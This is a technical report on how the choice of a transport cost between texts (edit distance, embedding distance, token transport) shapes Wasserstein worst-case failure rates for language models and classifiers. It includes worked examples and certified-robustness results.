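# Transport costs on text for Wasserstein worst-case failure rates of language models

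## How a transport cost on text enters a worst-case failure rate

People usually test a language model by running it on a set of prompts and reporting the share on which it behaves wrongly. That share describes only those prompts. Later users will write prompts with different wording, spelling and layout, and the model may fail more often on them. A worst-case failure rate tries to allow for this by taking the highest probability of failure over a family of prompt distributions near the tested one, where a prompt distribution assigns a probability to every possible prompt.

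In this report the family is a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions reachable by altering the tested prompts at a limited average cost. The mathematics works with almost any cost of turning one text into another, so the tester has to choose one, and the choice can greatly change the reported rate.

The method comes from operations research, where distributionally robust optimization means choosing a decision that performs well under the worst distribution in some set. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place it between two older approaches, which are optimizing for a single known distribution and guarding against the worst single case without using probabilities. For a language model, the first approach gives the ordinary test score. The second gives a 100% failure rate if the model fails on even one text, and since every model does, it is useless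 here.

### Tokens, embeddings and cosine distance

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A separately trained program called an encoder can also compute a sentence embedding, a single vector for a whole text. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions.

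The usual way to compare two such vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, so results stated in one convert easily to the other.

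Write $c(x,y)$ for the cost of turning text $x$ into text $y$. It can be the distance between their sentence embeddings, the cost of matching the tokens of one text to those of the other, or the Levenshtein distance, which is the least number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) calls this function the ground cost. It is also called the "ground metric" or "transport cost".

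### The Wasserstein ball

The centre of the ball is the nominal distribution $P_0$. With $N$ tested prompts it normally gives each of them probability $1/N$. The failure set $A$ is the set of all texts on which the model behaves wrongly, including the vast majority that nobody has tried. (A model that picks its words at random may fail on the same prompt one time in ten. The tester then needs a convention, such as judging the reply that the model gives with the randomness switched off.)

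To compare $P_0$ with another distribution $Q$, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, picture two piles of dirt and ask for the cheapest way of turning one into the other. A transport plan is the list of instructions: how much dirt goes from each place to each other place. With text, the places are prompts and the dirt is probability. A plan might leave 99 of 100 prompts alone, and for the last one leave half of its 1% in place and send the other half to a misspelled version. Formally, a plan $\pi$ is a joint distribution of a pair $(X,X')$ in which $X$ follows $P_0$ and $X'$ follows $Q$. The Wasserstein distance for the cost $c$ is the average cost of the cheapest plan, and the ball of radius $r$ contains everything within that distance:

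$$W_c(P_0,Q)=\min_{\pi}\;E_\pi[c(X,X')],\qquad \mathcal{B}_r=\{Q : W_c(P_0,Q)\le r\}.$$

*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) describes the radius of the ball as a transport budget, which is the most useful way to think of it here.

The most common alternative to a Wasserstein ball is a neighbourhood based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. Chen and colleagues point out that, for small samples in general, such a neighbourhood contains only distributions on outcomes already in the sample. For a language model, these distributions reweight the tested prompts and never add a new one, whereas a Wasserstein ball also includes distributions on new texts. If the model passed all 100 tests, the worst-case failure rate over the Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood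 would be zero at every radius.

### Moving the closest prompts first

The worst distribution in the ball can be found by sorting a list of numbers, one for each tested prompt, even though the ball contains infinitely many distributions over all possible texts.

Define the distance to failure of a prompt as the lowest cost of changing it into a text on which the model fails:

$$d(x)=\min_{y\in A}c(x,y).$$

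Let $d(x)$ be the minimum cost of moving prompt $x$ into the failure set, so $d(x)=0$ if the model already fails on $x$. For any distribution $Q$ in the ball, take a transport plan that costs at most $r$, and let $t(x)$ be the fraction of $x$'s probability that the plan moves into the failure set. All the probability that $Q$ puts on failing texts came from tested prompts, so the failure rate under $Q$ is $E[t(X)]$. Moving probability from $x$ into the failure set costs at least $d(x)$ per unit, so the plan costs at least $E[t(X)d(X)]$. Therefore $E[t(X)d(X)] \le r$.

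The argument also runs backwards. Pick any fractions $t(x)$ between 0 and 1 with $E[t(X)d(X)]\le r$. Send that fraction of each prompt to its nearest failing text and leave the rest where it is. The result lies in the ball and fails with probability at least $E[t(X)]$. So the worst-case failure rate is

$$\max\big\{\,E[t(X)] \;:\; 0\le t\le 1,\;\; E[t(X)\,d(X)]\le r\,\big\}.$$

(If there is no nearest failing text, only an endless series of nearer ones, $d(x)$ is the limit of their costs, and the formula still holds for every positive radius as a least upper bound.)

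Each failing prompt contributes $1/N$ to the failure rate, so prompts differ only in their distance to failure. The worst case therefore moves the nearest prompts first and continues in order of distance until the transport budget runs out. If the remaining budget can't move the last prompt in full, only part of its probability mass moves. Chen and colleagues state this rule for a finite sample and describe the worst-case distribution as transporting the data "in a greedy fashion".

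Take 100 prompts, with distances in the units of some cost:

| Prompts | Distance to failure | Cost of moving them all | Running total | Failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 53 | 20 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 853 | 100 |

The measured failure rate is 2%. A radius of 0.2 allows an average cost of 0.2 per prompt, or a total of 20 across the 100 prompts. The first three rows use 13 of that total. The remaining 7 covers 1.75 prompts at a cost of 4 each, so the worst-case failure rate is 2 + 3 + 5 + 1.75 = 11.75%.

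The table also gives the radius at which the worst-case rate reaches a given level. The rate first reaches 10% at a total of 13, which is a radius of 0.13. Chen and colleagues prove in general that a model's worst-case rate stays at or below a level $\varepsilon$ exactly when the transport cost of moving the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sample closest to failure is at least the radius.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give the same quantity as a minimum over a single number $\lambda$:

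$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda r+E\big[\max(0,\,1-\lambda d(X))\big]\Big\}.$$

This formula never underestimates the worst-case rate. For any permitted $t$ and any $\lambda\ge 0$, the unspent budget $r-E[t(X)d(X)]$ is not negative, so adding $\lambda$ times that amount to $E[t(X)]$ cannot reduce the total. The sum equals $\lambda r+E[t(X)(1-\lambda d(X))]$, which is at most the expression in the braces. Blanchet and Murthy prove that this expression equals the worst-case rate at the best $\lambda$. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is 1/4, and the formula again gives 0.05 + 0.0675 = 0.1175. The number $1/\lambda$ is the distance at which the budget runs out, here 4. When $t(X)$ is always 0 or 1, the worst-case rate is the share of tested prompts whose distance to failure is at most $1/\lambda$.

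The transport cost affects the worst-case failure rate only through $d(x)$, and only for the prompts closest to failure. If the last 80 prompts had been at distance 1,000 instead of 10, the rate would still have been 11.75%. At small radii, the rate depends almost entirely on the lowest-cost changes, because a small increase in the radius raises the rate by that increase divided by $d(x)$ for the prompts being moved at that point.

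Second, $d(x)$ is hard to know. In the problems that Chen and colleagues treat, the unsafe set has flat boundaries and the distance to it is a short formula. The failure set of a language model has no formula. If a search finds a failing variant of a prompt, the cost of that variant is only an upper bound on $d(x)$, and using it in the rule gives a worst-case rate that may be too low. A proof that no failure exists within a certain cost gives a lower bound on $d(x)$, and using that bound gives a rate that may be too high.

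### What a cost must satisfy

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in a later survey also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, require only that the transport cost is never negative, that it is zero when a text is left unchanged, and that it meets a mild continuity condition. Any cost between texts meets the continuity condition automatically, because texts are discrete.

The transport cost need not be a metric. A metric is symmetric (the cost is the same in both directions) and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour never costs less than the direct route). Blanchet and Murthy note that these properties matter if the Wasserstein distance itself is to be a metric between distributions, but the derivation above used neither. Introducing a typing error can therefore be assigned a lower cost than correcting one. Cosine distance is also acceptable, although it breaks the triangle inequality,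 because two turns of 45 degrees cost about 0.59 in total and a single turn of 90 degrees costs 1.

The transport cost can also be infinite, which rules out a change entirely. If every failing variant of a prompt lies at infinite cost, no finite budget can move that prompt to a failure, so the worst-case rate can stay below 100% however large the radius.

Blanchet and Murthy's 2016 theorem excluded transport costs of zero between different texts, but later versions allow them, including the one in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen, 2021). Suppose that changing capital letters costs zero and that, besides the 2 prompts that fail as written, 9 more fail in lower case. All 11 are then at distance zero from a failure, so the worst-case rate is 11% even at radius zero, where the ball contains many distributions besides the tested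 one. A tester probably wants this for capital letters, but it is less welcome when the zero is an accident. For example, an encoder that cuts off its input after 512 tokens computes the same vector for two long prompts that differ only in their last line, which is often where the question is.

The 0–1 cost, at the other extreme, is 1 for any change, from a missing comma to a completely new prompt. The cost of a plan is then the share of probability that it moves, and the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If $Q$ gives an event $B$ more probability than $P_0$ does, any plan must move at least the difference from outside $B$ to inside. A plan that leaves the probability shared by the two distributions in place, and moves only the excess, moves exactly the largest such difference.

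Under the 0–1 cost, every passing prompt is at distance 1 from failure, provided the model fails on some text. The worst-case failure rate is therefore the measured rate plus the radius, up to 100%. In the example that is 2% + 20% = 22%, and any other model with a measured rate of 2% would also get 22%, even if its failures were far harder to trigger. The ball allows up to a fifth of the prompts to be replaced with any text, so the worst-case rate gives no information about the model beyond its test score.

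Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann also treat a cost between the two cases. It is 0 for changes up to a threshold $s$ in some underlying distance and 1 for larger changes. The rule then gives the share of prompts with a failing variant within $s$, plus the radius. With the table's distances as the underlying ones, a threshold of 2 and a radius of 0.2, the result is 10% + 20% = 30%.

### Radii under different costs have different units

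A radius of 0.2 has given worst-case failure rates of 11.75%, 22% and 30% on the same set of prompts. All three are correct. They differ because the radius is an average cost, so its meaning depends on which cost is used. Under the Levenshtein distance, 0.2 allows one changed character in one prompt out of five. Under the 0–1 cost, it allows a fifth of the prompts to be replaced with any other text. Under cosine distance, it allows an average shift of 0.2 in the embeddings, and how much rewording that takes depends on the encoder. Even within one cost the scale is arbitrary, since doubling both the cost and the radius leaves the ball unchanged. Comparing worst-case rates under two costs at the same numerical radius is therefore meaningless.

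Kuhn and colleagues interpret the radius statistically, as the largest error one wants protection against when a sample stands in for the true distribution. This interpretation does not help much with embeddings, because they report that in a space of $m$ dimensions the distance between a sample of $N$ points and the true distribution cannot in general shrink faster than $N^{-1/m}$. With 768 dimensions, a common size for sentence embeddings, going from a thousand prompts to a million reduces $N^{-1/m}$ by less than 1%. Real text does not spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, so the distance may shrink faster than this, but it is hard to base a radius on that possibility.

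Ichiba and Shi (2026) take a more practical approach in *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport*, a paper on financial risk. They choose an alternative model that they want the ball to cover, estimate the transport cost between it and the baseline, and use that as the budget. For text, the alternative could be a second collection of prompts, perhaps from a later month or a different group of users. A tester could compute its distance from the first collection under each cost and use that distance as the radius for that cost. The radii would differ, but each ball would be just large enough to include the same observed shift.

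### Two errors

Ichiba and Shi write that transport costs "determine which changes of a stochastic law are considered small". A cost on text can be wrong about this in two ways, and each cost in the following sections is tested for both.

One error is to assign a high cost to harmless changes, meaning changes in wording, spelling or layout that should not alter the correct response. If a model fails when a user rephrases a question, and rephrasing has a high cost, then $d(x)$ is large for that prompt, the failure stays outside the budget, and the reported rate is too low. In the example, suppose that the 15 prompts at distances 2 and 4 fail after a simple rewording, and that a different cost puts this rewording at 12. The budget of 20 then covers the 3 prompts at distance 1 and 1.7 of the prompts at distance 10, so the worst-case rate drops from 11.75% to 6.7% even though the model has not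 changed.

Raising the radius until the rewordings fit again works only if no undesirable change has a lower transport cost than they do. The scale of a transport cost is arbitrary, so a rewording's cost is high or low only relative to that of other changes. The relevant comparison is with edits that change the meaning, and therefore the correct response. For example, adding "Please tell me: " to the start of "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with alcohol?" has a Levenshtein distance of 16, while changing "safe" to "unsafe" has a distance of 2 and reverses the correct answer. Any radius large enough to allow the prefix also allows eight such reversals.

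The other error is to assign a low transport cost to edits that change meaning. The ball then includes shifts to different requests. If the model does fail on those requests, the worst-case rate is correct, but it describes a shift from one set of questions to another, which few people would call small. The more serious problem arises when the tester keeps using the correct answer to the original prompt $x$. Every text on which the model's answer differs from the right answer to $x$ then counts as a failure, including texts on which a different answer is right.

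A model that answers every possible question correctly has an empty true failure set, so its worst-case failure rate is zero at every radius. Now suppose that each of the 100 prompts has a one-word edit that reverses the right answer, that this edit has transport cost 1, and that the tester grades the edited prompts against the old answers. Each prompt is then at distance 1 from an apparent failure, so at a radius of 0.2 the tester reports a worst-case failure rate of 20%, even though all the model's answers are correct.

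Keeping the old answer is standard practice in the numerical problems for which researchers developed the theory. Blanchet and colleagues illustrate it with linear regression, which predicts a number from other numbers. Their cost for moving an input and its correct response is the squared change in the input plus $a$ times the squared change in the response. If the constant $a$ is infinite, only the input can change. This is often reasonable for numerical measurements, because a slightly different input usually has nearly the same correct response. In text, changing a single word can change the correct response completely, so a tester must either use a cost that is high for such edits or work out the correct answer again for every text that the plan moves.

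## Edit distance and certificates for text classifiers

The simplest transport cost on text is the Levenshtein distance, usually counted in single-character edits. For example, the distance between "stale" and "tales" is 2. Deleting the first letter of "stale" and adding an "s" at the end gives "tales". One edit is not enough because the words have the same length, so it would have to be a replacement. A replacement changes only one position, and these words differ in all five.

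A program computes the distance by comparing first letters. If they match, it drops both and continues with the rest. If they differ, it tries deleting, inserting and replacing, and keeps the cheapest. For strings that begin with the letters $a$ and $b$ and continue with $x$ and $y$:

$$d(ax,by)=\begin{cases} d(x,y) & \text{if } a=b,\\ 1+\min\{d(x,by),\;d(ax,y),\;d(x,y)\} & \text{if } a\ne b.\end{cases}$$

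The distance from any string to the empty string is its length.

The Hamming distance, a cruder measure, is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ, which is 5 for "stale" and "tales". *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) proves that the Levenshtein distance never exceeds the Hamming distance for sequences of equal length. It can be smaller because a deletion and an insertion together can realign two shifted sequences. As a transport cost, the Hamming distance assigns infinite cost to every insertion and deletion.

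Both distances can also count words or tokens instead of characters, and the unit affects which texts are close. Replacing "safe" with "dangerous" takes one word edit or seven character edits. Dropping the space in "a lot" takes one character edit but two word edits, a replacement and a deletion. Token edits are the least predictable, because a tokenizer may store "important" as a single token but split the misspelling "imprtant" into three, so that one missing letter takes three token edits.

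### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

A search for failing variants gives only an upper bound on a prompt's distance to failure. For text classifiers, which sort texts into a few fixed classes, researchers can prove that making up to some number of edits never changes the answer. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the number of edits it covers is the certified radius.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, introduced a method called LipsLev that computes a certified radius in a single run of the classifier. The classifier gives text $x$ a score for every class and picks the highest. The margin $g(x)$ is the score of the right class minus the score of a rival class, so the classifier is right when its margin over every rival is positive. Suppose that some number $G$, a Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the margin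 can change:

$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le G\cdot d(x,x')\quad\text{for all texts } x'.$$

After $k$ edits the margin is then at least $g(x)-Gk$, which is positive as long as $k$ is below $g(x)/G$. The certified radius is this quotient, rounded down, for the rival class that gives the smallest value. With a margin of 2.7 and a constant of 1, no two edits can change the answer. (If the quotient is a whole number, the last edit could produce a tie.)

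Finding $G$ is difficult for a neural network. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a constant for the whole network, but the Levenshtein distance applies only to strings, and after the first layer the network works with sequences of vectors. LipsLev therefore uses the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which Chen and Ng proposed in 2004. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. For example, the ERP distance between the number sequences (3, 1) and (2) is 2, which is 1 for changing the 3 to a 2 and 1 for deleting the 1. If each vector is a one-hot encoding of a character, and the largest absolute coordinate measures length, the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

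The constants for the layers are as follows:

1. The embedding layer turns each character into a vector. One edit changes the sequence by at most the length of the longest embedding (for an insertion or deletion) or the largest distance between two embeddings (for a replacement), whichever is greater.
2. A convolutional layer computes each output vector from $q$ neighbouring input vectors, multiplying each by its own matrix. Every input vector therefore affects $q$ outputs, and the constant is the sum of the norms of the $q$ matrices, where a matrix's norm is the most it can stretch a vector.
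3. The next step sets negative numbers to zero. This never increases a distance, so its constant is 1.
4. The network adds up the vectors from all positions. Two such sums differ by at most the ERP distance between the sequences, so the constant is again 1.
5. The last layer multiplies the sum by a weight vector for each class. The constant for a margin is the size of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

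Ordinary training makes the product very large. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a classifier this way on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. It reached 89.0% accuracy, but its constant was about 2,850, so certifying a single edit would take a margin of about 2,850, and they could certify none of its answers. They therefore divide each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps the overall constant at 1 or below. The constrained classifier got 62.8% right on the same validation data, where always giving the more common label gets 55.7%.

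The table gives the main test results. "Attacked" is the accuracy that remains after the program Charmer searches for harmful edits, and "proved" is the share of texts that the classifier gets right with a certificate. The experiments used three ways of measuring vector length, and each row shows the one with the highest proved accuracy at two edits.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attacked, 1 edit | Proved, 1 edit | Attacked, 2 edits | Proved, 2 edits |
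|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics of news items) | 74.80% | 62.20% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 69.69% | 45.26% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 69.57% | 61.17% | 28.73% | 52.20% | 6.80% |
| Fake-News (unreliable articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

The true accuracy under the worst edits lies between the attacked and the proved figure. For one edit on AG-News, an exhaustive check of every possible edited string, up to 85,686 for a text, found a true accuracy of 62.07%. The attacked figure was very close to this, while the proved figure was 23 points lower. The exhaustive check took about 29 seconds per text and the proof about 0.01 seconds. The Fake-News row is based on only 50 articles, but a larger run on 1,000 gave similar figures, with 88.93% proved at one edit and 4.27% at ten.

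None of this applies to language models yet. LipsLev covers convolutional networks that read text as single characters. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant unless someone modifies it, and its tokenizer would need a finite constant too. In October 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still described the method as a first step in bringing such certificates to text.

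### Certificates from random deletion

Another kind of certificate requires no knowledge of the network. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of a sequence, randomly deletes each element of each copy with probability $p$, runs the classifier on the copies, and takes a vote. The resulting system is called the smoothed classifier.

It resists edits because deletion often removes them. Suppose that $r$ edits turn $x$ into $x'$. Line up the two texts and make the same random choice for both wherever they match or one word replaces another. With probability at least $p^r$ the deletion removes every edited word, and the two thinned copies are then identical. The share of votes for any class therefore differs by at most $1-p^r$ between $x$ and $x'$. If the leading class has a share $\mu$ on $x$, it keeps at least half of the votes on $x'$ as long as

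$$\mu-1+p^r\ge\tfrac12,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r\le\frac{\log(3/2-\mu)}{\log p}.$$

(Huang and colleagues obtain the same bound by a longer route, through the longest sequence that the two texts have in common.)

Even a unanimous vote ($\mu=1$) gives a limited radius, because the condition becomes $p^r\ge 1/2$. Deleting 80% of the words can therefore certify at most 3 edits, deleting 90% at most 6, and deleting 95% at most 13. RS-Del was first used on computer programs, which are long enough to classify even after heavy deletion. With $p$ at 99.5%, a malware detector kept a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 changed bytes.

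*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to any number of classes and applied it to text, counting edits in words separated by spaces. The base classifier was RoBERTa, trained on thinned texts. On AG-News, its accuracy was 94.84% before smoothing and 93.33% after, with a median certified radius of 2 words. On two datasets of longer texts, spam and unreliable news, the median radius was 6 words, the largest that 90% deletion allows. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes more from longer texts, which raised the mean certified radius by over 50% on average.

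These certificates are weaker than LipsLev's because they apply to the smoothed classifier rather than the original one, and because they are only probabilistic, since no one can run the classifier on every possible thinned copy. The CERT-ED experiments used 1,000 copies to predict the class and 4,000 to estimate a lower limit on $\mu$ at 95% confidence. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses one run for the certificate instead of thousands, but guarantees only that wrong approvals stay below 5% of texts on average. On AG-News this cut certified accuracy at one edit from 84.7% to 66.3%, and the single-run certificate covers only insertions.

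Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LipsLev with RS-Del on their own AG-News classifier, which they had not trained on thinned text. At one character edit, RS-Del certified 4.60% of texts and LipsLev certified 38.80%. The comparison puts RS-Del at a disadvantage, since Huang and colleagues warn that smoothing generally works poorly without training on thinned text. CERT-ED's results with RoBERTa look much better, with a certified radius of at least 2 words for at least half of the AG-News texts. That radius covers every single-character edit, because one such edit changes at most two words (when it splits a word or joins two).

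Random deletion treats the classifier as a black box, so it could in principle be applied to a language model. Related methods already certify language models under the Hamming distance. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) hide random words from the model Alpaca, then have it fill the gaps and classify the result. *CluCERT* (2025) also certifies language models against replaced words. As Huang and colleagues note in the CERT-ED paper, inserting a single word invalidates any certificate of this kind.

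Classification is a favourable case, though, because many words in a news item indicate its topic. The question "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with alcohol?" has eight words, and deleting 80% of them leaves fewer than two on average. A tester would learn little about the model people use from a certificate for a model that answers such fragments.

### From certified radii to a worst-case rate

Each of these certificates applies to one text. Their extension to a Wasserstein ball follows from the rule of moving the closest prompts first, but it does not appear in the certificate papers.

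Edit distance is a whole number, so every text that the classifier gets right is at least one edit away from a failure. Moving a share $s$ of the probability into the failure set therefore takes an average of at least $s$ edits per text, and the worst-case failure rate is at most the clean error plus the radius. A radius of 0.1 edits per text adds at most 10 percentage points.

That bound holds for any model. Certificates improve it, because a text with certified radius $R$ is at least $R+1$ edits from failure, and the rule can use this lower bound in place of the true distance. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that CERT-ED's certified accuracy on AG-News is 91.0% at zero token edits and 84.7%, 75.2%, 60.3%, 38.2% and 14.5% at one to five. Out of 100 texts, 9 count as failures, 6.3 are at least one edit from failure, 9.5 at least two, 14.9 at least three, and so on. A Wasserstein radius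 of 0.5 allows 50 edits across the 100 texts. Moving the 6.3 and 9.5 texts to failure takes 6.3 + 19 = 25.3 edits, and the remaining 24.7 move 8.2 texts at three edits each. The worst-case rate is therefore at most 9 + 6.3 + 9.5 + 8.2 = 33.0%. The same calculation with LipsLev's AG-News figures gives the other half of this table.

| Average edits per text | Convolutional classifier (characters), no certificate | With LipsLev | RoBERTa (tokens), no certificate | With CERT-ED |
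|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.2% | 35.2% | 19.0% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 75.2% | 68.2% | 59.0% | 33.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 90.8% | 100% | 47.2% |

LipsLev makes no difference at a radius of 0.1, because 36% of the texts are correct but uncertified and the whole budget is used up on them. CERT-ED helps much more, since few of its texts lack a certificate. The two halves of the table use different units, so a radius of 0.5 gives a different ball in each. The CERT-ED column also leaves out the chance that a certificate is wrong. At 95% confidence, at most 5% of the certificates are wrong on average, and each wrong one can add at most one text to the worst case, so correcting for this would raise the failure rate by at most 5 points on average.

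A Lipschitz constant also limits how far the average margin can fall. Under any transport plan, the average change in $g$ is at most $G$ times the plan's cost, so for every distribution $Q$ in a ball of radius $r$ around the nominal distribution $P_0$:

$$E_Q[g]\ge E_{P_0}[g]-G\,r.$$

This is the easy half of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. The other half applies when the cost is a metric, and the Levenshtein distance is one, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions then equals the largest amount by which the average of a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can differ between them. It follows that no better bound on the average margin is possible from the constant and the radius alone. Because of this equality, machine-learning researchers also use such functions to estimate Wasserstein distances, a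 use that *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) mentions.

The average margin is a poor guide to the failure rate. Suppose two classifiers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an average margin of 2. The first has a margin of 2 on every text, so each failure requires at least two edits, and at most 5% of texts can fail within a radius of 0.1. The second has a margin of 0.01 on half of the texts and 3.99 on the rest. A single edit may be enough to flip a text in the first half, so the limit on its failure rate is 10%. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein lower bound on the average margin is 1.9 for both.

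SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt before the model reads it. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) gives a certificate for SmoothLLM that also counts edits, but it starts from a prompt that already defeats the model's safety training and concerns how many changed characters usually stop that prompt from working. It therefore gives no lower bound on the distance from an ordinary prompt to a failure.

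### Paraphrases and reversals

The Levenshtein distance handles typing errors well. A missing letter or a doubled comma adds 1 to the distance, so a failure triggered by such an error is close to the tested prompt. It handles other harmless changes less well. Typing a prompt in capitals adds 1 per letter, or nothing if the tester first converts everything to lower case, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues do.

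Edit distance can be too large between paraphrases and too small between prompts with different meanings, which are the two ways a transport cost on text can go wrong. "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" and "Can I eat this mushroom without getting ill?" ask for the same information, but they are six word edits apart, and at least 15 character edits apart because the second is 15 characters longer. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in the first question takes only one word edit or two character edits. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.1 word edits per prompt is therefore large enough to reverse one prompt in ten this way or to paraphrase one in sixty.

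The same problem affects the certificates, because each one guarantees the same answer for every text within its radius, including texts for which a different answer is right. The RS-Del paper gives the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one word must get at least one of them wrong, so in this case a larger certified radius is evidence of a worse classifier.

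Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained SST-2 classifiers with a heavy penalty on the Lipschitz constant. One of them reached 55.7% proved accuracy at one edit, while the comparable LipsLev classifier reached 7.3%. But the penalized classifier had learned to give almost every sentence the same label, so edits rarely changed its answers, and its clean accuracy was 56.2%.

How much a few edits matter depends on the task. Huang and colleagues observe in the CERT-ED paper that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective, whereas detecting fake news usually draws on features of the whole text. Their accuracy fell most on IMDB, from 93.47% to 88.26%, which they suggest is because of single words such as "not". LipsLev's results fit the same pattern, with 75.33% certified at two edits on Fake-News and 1.83% on SST-2. Length probably matters too, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues found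 shorter texts harder to certify on both datasets they checked. The worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein ball under this cost will therefore tend to change short prompts, where one edit is most likely to alter the meaning.

Some earlier certificates avoid reversals by allowing only synonym swaps, which amounts to giving every other edit an infinite cost. Zhang and colleagues reject this because in practice no one knows in advance which changes users will make. Synonym-only certificates also don't cover paraphrases that reorder a sentence. The AdaptDel paper still uses edit distance but lists it as a limitation, calling it a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning.

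## Comparing texts token by token

Under the word-level Levenshtein distance, replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" counts as one edit, and so does replacing it with "deadly". A transport cost based on word vectors can assign different values to these two replacements. It represents each text as a distribution over the vectors of its words or tokens, and measures how far one text's distribution must move to become the other's.

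### Word Mover's Distance

This family of costs goes back to the Word Mover's Distance, which *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) introduced for comparing documents. Each word has a fixed vector, learned from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. In the simplest version, a text of $n$ words puts probability $1/n$ on each word's vector. The distance between two texts is the smallest average distance that this probability must travel to get from one text's vectors to the other's.

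Transport now happens at two levels. Moving words between texts gives the cost $c(x,y)$, and the Wasserstein ball is then defined by moving probability mass between prompts at that cost.

Take the texts "cheap safe drug" and "inexpensive medicine", with these invented distances between the word vectors:

| | inexpensive | medicine |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| safe | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| drug | 1.1 | 0.3 |

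Each word of the first text holds 1/3 of the probability, and each word of the second must receive 1/2. The cheapest plan sends all of "cheap" to "inexpensive" and all of "drug" to "medicine". Both targets are then 1/6 short, so "safe" splits evenly between them. The distance is

$$\tfrac13(0.2)+\tfrac13(0.3)+\tfrac16(1.0)+\tfrac16(0.9)\approx 0.48.$$

Most of this comes from "safe", which has no counterpart in the second text.

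The weakness of this distance is that it ignores word order. "Convert euros to dollars" and "Convert dollars to euros" contain the same four words, so their word distributions are identical and the distance between them is zero. Both requests therefore lie in the same Wasserstein ball at every radius, including zero, and a tester who reuses the first request's reference answer would count a correct reply to the second as a failure.

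### Vectors that depend on context

A transformer computes a hidden state for each token, a vector that depends on both the token and the tokens around it. The word "dollars" gets one vector after "Convert" and another after "to", so the two currency requests no longer coincide.

A transformer computes a new set of vectors in every layer, so the tester has to decide which to use. Colombo, Staerman and colleagues (2021) compare three methods in *Automatic Text Evaluation through the Lens of Wasserstein Barycenters*. BERTScore uses the layer that works best on validation data. MoverScore merges each token's vectors across layers with a kind of average. The paper's own method, BaryScore, treats each layer's output as a cloud of points and looks for the Wasserstein barycenter, the cloud with the smallest total Wasserstein distance to all of them. It then measures the transport distance between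 the barycenters of the two texts.

These methods score a machine-written text against a human reference, and Colombo and colleagues judged them by how well their scores agreed with human ratings. BaryScore agreed with the ratings better than the other methods based on the encoder BERT on translation, summarization, image captioning and descriptions of data, which is some evidence that token transport tracks meaning. But the rated texts came from ordinary systems, whose outputs rarely differ from the reference by one deliberately chosen word.

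Using context also has a drawback, because a single edit can change the vectors of unedited words. The transport cost of an edit therefore depends on where it occurs and on how the encoder spreads its effect.

### How SOL compares two corpora

Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, built a distance between whole collections of text, mainly to measure how closely the output of a text generator matches real text. They note that the set of token sequences "has no natural semantic ground metric", and they take one from a transformer instead. A text $x$ of $n$ tokens becomes a cloud of hidden states with equal weights:

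$$T(x)=\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n}\delta_{h_l(x)},$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the hidden state at token $l$ and $\delta_h$ is a unit of probability placed at the point $h$.

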